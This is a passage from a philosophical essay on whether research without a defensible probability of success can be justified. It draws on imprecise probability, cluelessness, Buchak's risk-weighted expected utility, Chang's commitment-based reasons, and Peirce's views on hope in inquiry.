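Orthodox Bayesians would reject the range because they hold that a rational person has one exact probability for every claim, however thin the evidence. Adam Elga defends this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), which starts with an example that seems to count against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. The evidence doesn't seem to support any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so it is natural to think that one's confidence should cover a range, such as 10% to 80%.

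Elga objects that people with such ranges can make bad choices. Someone gives a claim a probability of 10% to 80% and learns that she will be offered two bets on it, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so she should not refuse both. Anyone with a precise probability will accept at least one, since A is favourable below 60% and B above 40%. But for the person with the range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to +$12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to +$10. A permissive rule therefore allows her to refuse each bet when it is offered, and she may miss the guaranteed $5.

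Research funding could have this structure. Suppose the claim is that a problem is soluble. One programme looks for the solution and yields a gain only if there is one, while another looks for ways to manage without it and yields a gain only if there is none. A funder who refuses both because each depends on an unknown probability might be turning down a gain that funding both would guarantee.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. The person might always bet as if her probability were at the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But if her evidence does not fix a probability, it would be odd for it to fix the value of a $100 bet at exactly $45. She might instead treat refusing A as a plan to accept B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. B offers Sally the same gains and losses whether or not she has already refused A, so it is hard to see why it would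 be irrational for her to refuse B in one case but not in the other. Some philosophers disagree and think people can be bound by their plans.

Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich found a gap in the argument. They pointed out that maximin, one rule for imprecise probabilities, does rule out refusing both bets when the person using it thinks ahead. Such a person knows that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because its worst expected value is −$7.50, and she will end with nothing. If she accepts A, she will want B as well, because together they guarantee $5, so she accepts A. Elga agreed with the correction. It answers his argument as he stated it, but it requires accepting maximin's pessimism, and Mogensen notes that maximin can even lead people to pay to avoid free information.

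Bradley and Steele (2014) argue instead, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, that Elga's standards for a rational sequence of choices are too strict. This reply seems more promising. The two bets are troubling because the person can see in advance that they cancel each other's risk, but someone who sees this can assess them together without inventing a probability. The example gives funders a good reason to look at their projects together, but only a weak reason to think that each project has a precise chance of success.

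Even if Elga is right, his view supports the redundancy argument less than it seems to. Elga says that the same evidence may permit more than one precise probability. One funder may settle on an added probability of 0.00001 and another on 0.01. Both then have a definite expected value, but they reach opposite conclusions about the project, and having a number doesn't ensure that either funder can defend it to the other.

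### Numbers built from ignorance

The precise Bayesian could try to remove this freedom with the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. A familiar difficulty is that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), uses the example of a book drawn from a shelf. Red gets a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much less if each colour is listed separately.

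Research problems have the same difficulty. A problem is either soluble or insoluble, which suggests a 50% chance that it is soluble. But if there are three approaches, the possibilities might be that the first works, the second works, the third works or nothing does, which suggests 75%. The log-uniform prior also depends on such a choice, because it gives every doubling of researcher-years the same probability. In the earlier worked example, it gave the next 100 researcher-years a 15% chance of success if the problem was soluble. Giving every researcher-year between 100 and 10,000 the same probability is just as even-handed, and makes the chance 1%.

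Greaves does not think this discredits all reasoning from ignorance. Someone who knows only that another person is about to toss a coin should surely give heads a probability of one half, and medical statisticians often begin with a flat prior before seeing a trial's results. But the principle has to be restricted to cases where the possibilities really are symmetrical, and nobody has stated that restriction precisely. The log-uniform prior is therefore reasonably defensible when people know almost nothing except that a problem's scale is uncertain. The same reasoning does not support any figure for the chance that the problem is soluble at all, because people usually have conflicting reasons about that rather than none. Early progress may suggest that the problem is soluble and the failure of the best approaches that it is not, but there is no symmetry between these reasons that would justify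 a probability of 50%.

Ellsberg anticipates a more impatient version of the Bayesian's complaint, that a person who has put everything she knows into a best estimate has already counted the bad possibilities, so she should use the estimate and stop worrying about how little she knows. Ellsberg imagines her replying that she would back her estimate if she were betting pennies, but that when a lot is at stake she also wants to know how much she could reasonably expect to lose. Neither side will convince the other, because the Bayesian assumes that the quality of the evidence matters only through the probabilities, and the person at the urn denies this.

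### Effects that nobody can assess

The example assumes that the funder knows what the project's good and bad effects might be. But every action has later consequences that nobody can trace, and some philosophers think these leave us unable to say which actions are better. Greaves separates two versions of this worry. In the first, helping an old woman across the road delays other people's journeys, which may change which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. But walking past her could lead to the same result just as plausibly. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, though the actual effects almost certainly won't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and does not think it is a problem.

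Complex cluelessness arises when people have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Preventing child deaths from malaria may raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and there are serious arguments about whether a larger population would be good or bad. These considerations are too different to cancel out. Research can raise the same problem. Cheap fusion power would reduce pollution, but it might also make it cheaper to clear forests and mine the sea floor. If most of the value of fusion lies in long-run effects like these, the lowest defensible estimate of that value may be negative, in which case larger stakes do not help justify the research.

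Mogensen applies complex cluelessness to the choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of a young child for about $4,500, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. For someone who counts all future people equally, however, a tiny change in the chance of human extinction would outweigh both benefits, and the evidence does not show which donation changes it for the better. Under maximality, a donor who wants only to do the most good therefore need not prefer the malaria charity. Projects aimed directly at the long-term future face the same problem, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aims. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but doesn't know how to argue for them without understating the uncertainty.

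Greaves is more doubtful that the problem is so serious. People face conflicting reasons of the same kind when they choose a degree or a job, or decide whether to have children, and most manage without much distress. A researcher choosing a problem is in a similar position, which suggests that she can choose sensibly without resolving every uncertainty, though not that the problem she picks has the higher expected value. Herlitz (2019), in *Cluelessness and rational choice*, likewise argues that people who want to do the most good should accept that this aim only partly determines what they ought to do, and that they need not become sceptics as a result.

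The most recent version of the worry is about unawareness. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that people can't list the possible consequences that matter most, so neither explicit calculations nor informal best guesses can show that one action is better than another from an impartial point of view. The argument attracted so little public criticism that the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, ran an essay competition about it in the summer of 2026. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) announced a prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer.

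A commenter, Arepo, objected there that people should assign an expected value of zero to consequences they know nothing about, and update if they learn more. DiGiovanni holds that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly. Vasco Grilo, in a 2026 post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects the argument because it depends on imprecise probabilities.

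Zero is a reasonable estimate when the unknown effects of two options are symmetrical, as with the old woman. It is less reasonable for research because research and its alternatives are not equally likely to have unforeseen effects. Much of the point of research is to produce things that nobody foresaw. Past discoveries can offer some evidence of whether these surprises tend to be good, but they are better evidence about whole fields than about any single project.

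Kollin and colleagues try to preserve the common-sense idea that people should set aside effects they can't assess. In their example, a donation to a malaria charity is worth 10 to one child, and a donation to a wish charity is worth 1 to another. Future people get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% after a donation to the wish charity and somewhere between 30% and 80% after one to the malaria charity. The expected value of the wish donation is therefore 6, while that of the malaria donation is anywhere from −60 to +15. Neither donation is better when everyone is counted, but the malaria donation is better, by 10 to 1, if the donor sets aside future people.

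Kollin and colleagues develop this idea, which they call bracketing, in two forms. In the bottom-up form, the donor leaves out each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better and adds up the effects on the rest. In the top-down form, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one option is clearly better. They favour the top-down form because the bottom-up form can recommend an option that turns out worse whatever happens. Both forms can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, though they argue that a suitable rule for sequences of choices prevents this from leaving people worse off.

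Bracketing can help research with a clear intended benefit and obscure side effects, but it does not help in the worked example, where the intended benefit is in doubt. Suppose the people affected are patients who need a cure and taxpayers who fund the work. If the added probability lies between 0.00001 and 0.01, the project is clearly better for the patients and clearly worse for the taxpayers. Bracketing therefore leaves no one out, and the total still ranges from −9.9 to +90. If the work might also make a cure less likely, its effect on the patients becomes unclear. Bracketing would then have the funder count only the taxpayers and decline, which would be a strange way to decide about medical research because it ignores the people who need the cure.

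### Which part of the case fails

None of this refutes expected value as a way of combining probabilities and values. Every member of the imaginary committee uses it. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe maximin, maximality and E-admissibility as extensions of expected utility theory. All three rules reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability. When there is only one probability, they choose the option with the highest expected value.

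Expected value can still justify research, or rule it out, without a precise probability. In the worked example, the project isn't worth funding at any defensible probability if a solution is worth less than 1,000 researcher-years, and it is worth funding at all of them if a solution is worth more than 1,000,000. The redundancy argument succeeds in the second case, because expected value justifies the project without hope. Between the two figures, the funder can't defend premise 2. The upper figure is a thousand times the lower because the highest defensible probability is a thousand times the lowest, so better evidence about tractability would narrow the gap. If partial results raised the lowest probability to 0.0001, the upper figure would fall to 100,000.

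If no probability of success can be defended, a researcher can't claim to know the inputs that an expected-value calculation needs. Expected-value reasoning doesn't forbid her from going ahead, but she can't use it to show that her work is better than leaving the money unspent. Maximin, Hurwicz's criterion and Bewley's rule can each still produce an answer, but only by adding an attitude that comes from neither the probabilities nor the values. Maximin adds pessimism, Hurwicz's criterion adds some degree of optimism, and Bewley's rule adds attachment to the status quo.

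## Can hope or commitment settle a choice that expected value leaves open?

Hurwicz's criterion can guide a funder who has no single probability of success, but only after the funder supplies a degree of optimism that no evidence fixes. Hope might supply that optimism. The redundancy argument is wrong about what justifies research if hope can make a choice permissible that expected value forbids. But if hope only selects among options that are already permissible, the argument can still hold wherever expected value gives an answer, and hope has a role only in the remaining cases.

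### Giving the prize more weight

Rioux defends the bolder claim with Gabriel and Jules, the rejected novelists who share every relevant belief and desire. Both know that persisting could leave them poor and out of work. On Rioux's account, people choosing under risk have to balance wanting an option that might go very well against wanting one that is very likely to go fairly well. Gabriel keeps his attention on how good it would be to become a novelist, and so gives more weight to the first aim, while Jules gives more weight to the second. Rioux compares this to forming beliefs, where someone eager to have true beliefs needs less evidence than someone anxious to avoid false ones, and both may be reasonable.

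Only a hope to achieve something through one's own efforts has this effect. Bess, the patient in the drug trial, may draw strength from hoping that the drug will work, but Rioux doubts that such a hope changes how she weighs the two aims. A better case is a couple whose son vanished eight years ago. They want him back equally strongly and agree the chances are poor. When a photograph turns up showing a boy in a headscarf like their son's, the father throws himself into a new search and the mother refuses to take part. Rioux thinks both may be choosing rationally.

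Because expected value can't normally deliver that verdict, Rioux turns to risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013. It adds a third ingredient to probabilities and values, a function *r* that represents a person's attitude to risk. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, the score of an action *A* is

REU(*A*) = *v*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) × [*v*(*x*₂) − *v*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × [*v*(*x*ₙ) − *v*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

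The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is smaller than *p*, improvements count for less and the person is cautious. If it is larger, the person is inclined to take risks.

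Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives an example with outcomes worth 3, 5 and 6, which have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected value is 4.8. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² starts from 3, has a 70% chance of gaining at least 2 more and a 40% chance of gaining another 1 after that. The score is

3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14.

With *r*(*p*) = √*p*, it would be about 5.3.

Now suppose, using invented figures, that Gabriel has a 5% chance of gaining 100 if he persists and otherwise gets nothing, but is sure to get 10 if he quits. Persisting has an expected value of 5, so by expected value he should quit. If he hopes, and so uses the square-root weighting, persisting scores √0.05 × 100, or about 22, and he should carry on. If Jules squares his probabilities, persisting scores 0.25 for him. The table shows how the scores change with the odds.

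| Chance of success | Expected value of persisting | Score with *r*(*p*) = √*p* | Score with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 45 | 4 |
| 5% | 5 | 22 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.0001 |

Even with the square-root weighting, Gabriel should quit once his chance falls below 1%, which fits Rioux's warning about very low odds. Rioux also thinks a weighting can be unreasonable if it keeps someone from other things he values, as when endless resubmission ruins Gabriel's chance of a decent life outside work. Buchak excludes the most extreme attitude, that of considering only the best possible outcome. Almost every action has some chance of leading to something wonderful, so a person with that attitude could hardly choose between actions.

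These limits still allow a great deal. The square-root weighting turns one chance in 10 quadrillion into one in 100 million. Pascal's mugger could therefore get the wallet from a hopeful Pascal by promising slightly more than 100 million happy days, whereas a Pascal who followed expected value would demand more than 10 quadrillion. Only Rioux's appeal to a person's other projects could prevent this, and losing one wallet is unlikely to ruin them.

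### Is this hope, or only a taste for risk?

The formula doesn't refer to hope, so it gives the same answer for Gabriel as for a man who treats a 5% chance like a 22% chance because he is bored or likes to show off. Rioux leaves open whether the hopeful pattern of attention causes the weighting or is the weighting. If it is only a cause, hope explains why Gabriel takes risks, but his attitude to risk makes persisting rational, and boredom could have produced the same attitude. Hope itself contributes to the justification only if it is the weighting. Hoping would then mean taking risks for a particular goal that one wants and thinks possible, which seems an acceptable but rather thin sense of the word.

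Unlike a general taste for risk, hope varies from one part of life to another. Buchak's original theory gives each person a single *r* for every decision. Someone with the square-root weighting who faced a 1% chance of losing 100 would pay at most 0.50 to insure against it, although the expected loss is 1. Yet people can hope to become novelists and still insure their houses, so Rioux wants *r* to vary between areas of life. Buchak was reluctant to allow this because using different standards in different areas suggests that people can't compare outcomes across areas, and the theory assumes that they can. Rioux replies that Buchak has also expressed doubts about that assumption.

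That may be right about novels and houses, but it creates a problem for research, because a researcher has to compare her project with its best alternative. If she may use a generous weighting for the problem she loves and a strict one for everything else, she can make her favourite win almost any comparison.

A defender of the redundancy argument might say that Gabriel may simply value success more when it comes after long odds. For expected value to reproduce his score at a 5% chance, success would have to be worth about 447 instead of 100. At a 1% chance it would have to be worth 1,000. The same published novel would become more valuable as it became less likely to appear. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has worked out a careful version of this strategy, also discussed in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), which assigns values to outcomes together with the actions that produce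 them. Buchak accepts that this version is consistent but objects that its numbers no longer look like anybody's values. In one example, an outcome worth 6 gets a new value of 2.4, while an outcome worth 3 gets 5.1. Subtracting the same amount from all the original values, which should make no difference, can even change the order of the new ones. This seems a good reason to treat hope, if it matters here, as something other than extra value.

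Pettigrew's other objection is that people like Gabriel have preferences that do not match the best estimates of what their options are worth. Imagine one bet that pays 100 on heads and another that pays 100 on tails. However the coin lands, one bet will be worth 100 and the other nothing. Expected value puts each at 50, so the squared errors add up to 5,000. The square-root weighting puts each at about 71, so the squared errors add up to about 5,860. Buchak points out that having worse estimates as a set does not mean the person will choose an option that is worse whatever happens, which answers the charge of irrationality. But if a funder asks Gabriel how much good he expects persisting to do, the right answer is still 5, not 22.

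Buchak's theory also uses "rational" in a narrow sense, to mean only that a person's attitudes are consistent (Buchak 2012, *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*). By that standard, a man may rationally believe that aliens abducted him, as long as he also takes his evidence to support the belief. Whether he has good objective reasons for it is a separate question, about what Buchak calls reasonableness. So even if the theory is correct, it shows only that Gabriel is not inconsistent in persisting, not that Jules has overlooked a reason to persist. Rioux's account thus counts against the view that failing the expected-value test always makes a choice irrational, but it does not provide a reason that justifies the research.

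### One life and a hundred grants

The extra weight matters most to someone who faces a single large gamble. Suppose a funder supports a hundred researchers who each face Gabriel's choice, with independent results. If they all quit, the total is a sure 1,000. If they all persist, the expected total is 500, and the chance of beating 1,000, which takes more than ten successes, is only about 1%. A funder who applied the square-root weighting to the total would value everyone persisting at about 670, and so would prefer that everyone quit. The best mixture under this weighting is for about three of the hundred to persist, so a funder exactly as hopeful as Gabriel could still turn down nearly all of them.

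The weighting also depends on what the researcher counts as the prize. Recall the researcher whose work raises the chance of a $100 million solution from 1.9% to 2%, and so has an expected value of $100,000. If the prize is that somebody solves the problem, the square-root weighting makes her contribution worth

(√0.02 − √0.019) × $100 million ≈ $360,000.

If the prize is solving the problem herself, her chance of success is 0.1% and the weighted value is √0.001 × $100 million, or about $3.2 million. The patients who would benefit don't care who solves it. But Rioux ties the relevant hope to success through one's own efforts, which favours the larger figure.

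If a researcher hopes that someone, not necessarily her, will solve the problem, the same weighting oddly gives her less reason than expected value does to join a promising field, and more reason to join a nearly hopeless one. For example, if the field already had a 50% chance of success, an increase to 51% would count as only about 0.7 of a percentage point.

### When the probability is unknown

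Hope, as Rioux describes it, has to outweigh known odds, so it has less to overcome when the evidence doesn't settle the odds. Hurwicz's index of optimism looks like a natural measure of hope in such cases, since a person with a high index gives more weight to the most favourable estimate the evidence allows.

Hurwicz's criterion never favours an option that has a lower expected value under every probability in the range, but Buchak's theory sometimes does. If Gabriel knows that his chance is exactly 5%, for example, the best and worst estimates of persisting's expected value are both 5, and even the highest possible Hurwicz index can't make persisting look better than a sure 10. A funder who thinks that hope should never override the evidence could therefore accept a hopeful index while rejecting a hopeful *r*.

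Still, the index is better understood as a general temperament in the face of ignorance than as hope, because it applies to every option alike, while people hope for particular things. Suppose two unsolved problems have the same costs, the same stakes and the same range of probabilities. Any index gives them the same score, yet a researcher may long to solve one and find the other dull. She could use a higher index for the problem she longs to solve, but then her hope would determine the index, and she would still have to explain why wanting a solution entitles her to the more favourable estimate.

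E-admissibility and maximality are more permissive. Both allow either choice when a project looks worthwhile at some defensible probabilities and wasteful at others, so a researcher who follows her hope breaks neither rule. But she would also break neither rule by tossing a coin. To show that following hope isn't just an arbitrary way to choose, its defenders need to identify some advantage it has over tossing a coin.

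Hope might have the advantage of steadiness. If a project takes ten years and the researcher tosses a coin at the start of each year to decide whether to continue, she has about one chance in 1,000 of working through to the end, and she will probably spend a few years on work that yields nothing. A lasting hope would avoid this, but so would tossing a coin once and firmly committing to the result. Steadiness is therefore a reason for commitment, whether or not that commitment comes from hope.

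In *Risk and motivation* (2019), Buchak and Dylan Murray give such decisions a larger place in rational life. After a person has worked out what she values and what reasons she has, she must still settle how much risk of a bad outcome to accept for the chance of a good one. They argue that attitudes to risk are best understood as intentions, or policies by which people govern themselves, and that nearly every decision requires one. If so, Gabriel's weighting is a policy he has adopted rather than a passing mood, and others can ask whether he applies it consistently. This makes it less arbitrary than a coin toss, though a person can also apply a bad policy consistently.

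### Can a commitment create a reason?

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the will a larger role. In *Hard Choices*, Chang asks what makes some choices hard, starting with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Suppose neither tastes better to you. If they tasted equally good, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But you may still be unable to rank them, in which case they weren't equally good to begin with. Chang concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Two things are on a par when they are roughly comparable overall but so different in kind that the difference favours neither. Chang thinks choices between careers are often like this.

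The funder's deadlock passes the same test, because saving one researcher-year on the project did not break it. But the funder is stuck because nobody knows the probability of success, and a clear result about tractability would end the deadlock. With the sorbet and the pie, you already know how both taste, and no further facts would rank them. Chang's view therefore fits a researcher who understands two possible careers well and finds neither better. To apply it to the funder, one has to add that reasons can also run out, at least for now, for lack of evidence.

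Chang holds that people can create new reasons when the ones they have don't settle a choice. Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, argues for this using the case of love. Suppose Harry is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You have no reason to pay for every stranger who wants to see a show, but you may well have a reason to pay for Harry if he is your friend or lover. A promise gives a person a reason because a general principle already requires people to keep promises. Chang argues that the inner commitment in a loving relationship creates a reason by itself, without any such principle. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, uses the same idea to explain why one rational person has most reason to work on Wall Street while another has most reason to teach or to take up scuba diving.

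If this is right, a researcher who commits herself to a problem gains a reason to work on it that her colleague lacks. That reason would add to the justification from expected value, which would contradict the redundancy argument. Rioux makes a weaker claim, that hope changes how a person weighs her prospects but does not itself add a reason for pursuing a project.

The obvious objection is that people can't make a project worth doing by wanting or deciding to do it. Philosophers call creating reasons in this way bootstrapping. If it worked, an inventor of perpetual-motion machines could make his project reasonable by committing himself to it, and more reasonable by strengthening his commitment. Chang admits in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that it seems mysterious how anyone could create reasons by willing.

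Chang defends this power by restricting it to cases where people's existing reasons do not settle the matter. Physics settles the matter against the inventor, so his commitment adds nothing. The restriction deals with the most absurd cases, and it means that commitment can only select among options that were already permissible. In the example with known odds, where persisting was worth 5 and quitting 10, commitment would not help Gabriel unless he had reasons that those numbers left out.

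The restriction alone doesn't explain how hope could settle a choice. Chang raises an objection to Joseph Raz that also applies to hope. Raz suggested that if a pear and a banana can't be compared, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it, even though wanting it was no reason to choose it before. Chang replies that if the desire matters, it should have counted in the original comparison, and using it again counts it twice; if it doesn't matter, bringing it in changes the question. A researcher likewise can't bring back her desire for a solution as a tie-breaker by calling it hope.

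A commitment may avoid this difficulty because it did not exist when she compared the options, so she could not have counted it. That makes it a better candidate than hope for settling an open choice. Critics can still say that nothing favoured committing to one problem rather than the other, so she still chose arbitrarily when she made the commitment.

The step soon stops being arbitrary, because the researcher learns the methods, other people come to rely on her and changing course becomes harder. But an expected-value calculation already includes her new skills and what she would lose by switching. Chang needs a reason that remains after we count these things. It is easy to believe that a parent who buys Harry's ticket has such a reason, because the parent is not protecting an investment in the relationship. An unsolved problem has no similar claim on anyone. If another problem becomes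 slightly more promising and the researcher would lose nothing by switching, it is hard to see whom she would let down by leaving.

### Staying with the decision

Elizabeth Jackson gives hope a role in keeping commitments as the evidence changes. In *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, Jackson (2021) argues that all three attitudes can make it rational to act as if something is true, but that they require different amounts of evidence and desire. Belief needs good evidence but doesn't require desire. Faith needs a moderate amount of each. Hope needs only some chance of the outcome, though the hopes people build their lives around also involve a strong desire. A person can therefore move from belief to faith and then to hope as the evidence worsens, and rationally keep acting the same way. For instance, someone whose confidence that God exists has fallen to 20% may still go to church because it would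 be so good if God did exist. In *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, Jackson (2023) similarly argues that people who commit themselves to God as a bet can still hope if their confidence is too low for faith.

Hope does not always justify acting in this way. A walker who hopes that a frozen lake is solid, because crossing it would shorten the walk, should go round if the ice will probably break. But it may be right to cross the same ice to save a trapped child. Jackson explains the difference by how large and how likely the gains and losses are, which is expected-value reasoning. If the ice has a 20% chance of holding, for example, the gain must be more than four times the loss to justify crossing. Jackson assumes that rational action depends only on what a person thinks likely and what she wants. On that assumption, hope justifies acting because it contains a desire and a belief in some chance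 of success, and a defender of the redundancy argument can accept all of this.

Buchak defines acting on faith as taking a risk on a claim and preferring to commit now rather than wait for more evidence. For example, Ann and Erin each have a secret, and both think it 90% likely that Dan can keep one. Ann tells Dan her secret. Erin first asks a third party about Dan, is reassured, and then tells him hers. Both take the same risk, but only Ann shows faith, because she commits without looking for more evidence first.

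The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the expected value of the choice, and raises it if the evidence might change one's mind for the better. Refusing such evidence therefore needs a special justification under expected value. Buchak finds that faith can still be rational if three conditions hold together. The person must already be confident enough for the risky act to be the best choice, waiting must have some disadvantage, and any evidence she might find against her claim must be unlikely to be conclusive.

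Buchak's example compares a risky act, worth 10 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, with a safe act worth 1. Suppose the claim is that an approach will work, and the researcher gives it a 30% chance. Starting now has an expected value of 3. She could first run a test that is wrong 30% of the time, but a bad result would only lower the chance to about 16%, and starting would still beat the safe act. The test can't change her choice, so she should skip it if it causes any delay. A test that is wrong only 10% of the time is more useful, because a bad result would lower the chance to about 5% and she should then choose the safe act. This test raises her expected value from 3 to 3.36, so she should commit without it only if waiting for it would lower her expected value by more than 0.36.

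Faith of this kind protects only choices that expected value already supports, since Buchak's first condition fails for any choice that expected value rejects. Buchak's own theory of risk makes such faith rational in somewhat more cases, because cautious people may rationally refuse even free evidence for fear that it will mislead them out of a good choice. But this extension depends on giving extra weight to bad outcomes, while Rioux's hope gives extra weight to good ones, so a researcher with a single attitude to risk can't appeal to both.

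Buchak's definition of faith also allows a researcher to do her job of finding evidence about her problem, provided that her decision to stay does not depend on what she finds. Similarly, a Christian who searches the historical record to persuade other people may still have faith in the resurrection. In research, this kind of commitment is safest with a time limit. The researcher might commit for three years, ignore the monthly ups and downs when deciding whether to stay, and then reconsider in light of everything she has learned.

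### What to tell someone who does not share the hope

A researcher who hopes for a solution may have good reasons that nobody else shares. Rioux, in the paper about Betsy and her marathon, argues that hope helps a committed person notice new ways of reaching her goal. Betsy has to find those ways herself, which gives her a reason for hope that an onlooker doesn't have. Rioux also warns against turning such hope into a promise. A smoker who has often failed to quit shouldn't promise his partner that he will succeed this time, because a promise invites the partner to rely on it. He should say that he has decided to quit, that it will be hard and that he hopes to manage it. A researcher applying for funding is in much the same position, because she owes her funder an honest application.

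If expected value forbids her project and only her hope makes it permissible, she can give a funder little reason to support it. She can say that she accepts the risk, and if the years and savings are her own, she has a respectable defence in Buchak's theory. But the funder would be accepting an expected loss on every such grant for an attitude it does not share. Even if the funder did share it, pooling her grant with others would remove most of the attitude's effect.

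If no defensible range of estimates rules out a researcher's project, she can point out that the funder makes no mistake by supporting it. But a rival applicant with a different problem can say the same and may be just as hopeful. Her hope indicates which problem she will choose if she is free to choose, but it doesn't show that her problem deserves the money more. The funder needs its own policy for such cases, perhaps a fixed share of the budget for problems of unknown tractability, and can adopt one without hoping for any particular result.

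The researcher is in a more equal position with a colleague who is thinking of leaving. If both staying and leaving are permissible, neither can call the other's choice irrational. The researcher can explain what she finds exciting about the problem, and the colleague may come to share her hope. If she has a partial result that the colleague hasn't seen, she should start with that, because it could change the probabilities for both of them.

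## Must an inquirer hope that the problem can be solved?

Peirce gave hope a more basic role than settling close choices. He thought that anyone who investigates a question must hope that it has an answer and that people can find it, since otherwise investigating would be pointless. If he was right, a researcher relies on hope as soon as she starts work, whatever the result of her expected-value calculation.

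Peirce joined those two hopes because of his unusual theory of truth. He held that the true answer to a question is the one investigators would settle on if they inquired long enough and well enough, so a question that nobody could ever settle has no true answer. In *Of Hopes and Hinges*, Klemick defends Peirce on hope but rejects this theory. There is surely a fact about how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945, although nobody will discover it. A researcher doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because an answer that nobody can find is no use to her even if it exists.

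The hope Peirce had in mind concerns only the question under investigation, so someone working on fusion need not assume that every question in physics has an answer. She also need not be confident that her own question has one. Peirce thought that people often inquire without much confidence that they will make progress.

He also warned that needing something to be true is no evidence for it. If he had written cheques for $500, he needed to have $500 in the bank, but he had never found that this need affected his balance. Similarly, a researcher's need to assume that her problem is soluble is no evidence that it is.

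### The whist player and the general

Peirce's best example comes from whist, a card game in which two pairs of partners play thirteen tricks and the pair that wins more than six scores. When each player has three cards left, the player who leads may be able to win the deciding trick only if the other cards are distributed in one particular way. Peirce thought it plainly logical for her to lead as if they are. But she has no evidence for believing this, so she can logically only hope it.

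His other example is a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined. The general has to plan on the hypothesis that there is some way to capture it. Peirce thought that scientists facing puzzling facts are in the same situation, because they have to assume that the facts have an explanation and that human minds can reach it in a finite number of guesses.

Even a finite number of hypotheses may be far too many to test. Peirce (1901) observes in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives. If one of a million equally promising hypotheses were correct and each took a year to test, finding it would take about 500,000 years on average. Peirce concludes that people often do better to give up, however urgently they need the answer, unless they can trust themselves to guess right fairly early. He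 thought experience justified this trust when the subject was mechanics or how people think and feel. So even for Peirce, a researcher who hopes to succeed must still consider the time and resources her search would take, which was the subject of his economy of research.

Peirce closes his 1869 paper *Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic* with an argument that compares each person who reasons from experience to an insurance company. The company doesn't know what will happen to any one customer, but its errors balance out over many policies. This protection disappears if one policy is larger than all the others put together. Peirce thought that people who care more about their own fate than about everything else are like a company with such a policy. He concluded that logic requires them to identify with a community whose interests are wider than their own.

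Nothing shows that this community will last, however, since all living things might be destroyed at once. Peirce did not want to know the odds of that. He thought that odds are useful only in the long run, and here there is no long run, because the question arises once and everything depends on it. He compares humanity to a man fighting for his life. If the man isn't strong enough, it is "wholly indifferent to him how he acts", so the only assumption on which he can act rationally is the hope of success. (Monton, who also stresses that some gambles come only once, concludes instead that people may ignore their tiny chances of a prize.)

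Peirce's 1869 argument is little help to a researcher working on a particular problem. Peirce says the hope must not concern any private interest or definite fact, because then it might conflict with what people know. Whether somebody can build an economical fusion reactor is a definite fact, and evidence could show that nobody can. The argument supports hoping that inquiry as a whole has a future, and a researcher could hope for that while thinking that work on her own problem is a waste of time.

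### When acting as if is reasonable

Andrew Howat, another philosopher who writes on Peirce, doubts that hope can play the role Peirce gives it. If belief is a readiness to act, as Peirce often suggests, then acting as if a problem is soluble seems to be the same as believing it is. He also doubts that hope has its own standards, under which a person could reasonably hope for something she could not reasonably believe.

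Klemick replies that belief brings a feeling of confidence that hope lacks, and that different reasons justify the two attitudes. A belief is justified only if the evidence supports it. Unless a person knows that an outcome is impossible, the justification for hoping for it depends mostly on whether it makes sense to want it.

Acting on a reasonable hope is not always reasonable, as with the walker who hoped that the ice was solid. Klemick gives the example of a lottery with ten $1 tickets and a $1 million prize. Someone who buys a ticket can reasonably hope to win, but she shouldn't put down a deposit on a mansion before the draw, because she has a 90% chance of losing. Why, then, may the general act as if he will succeed?

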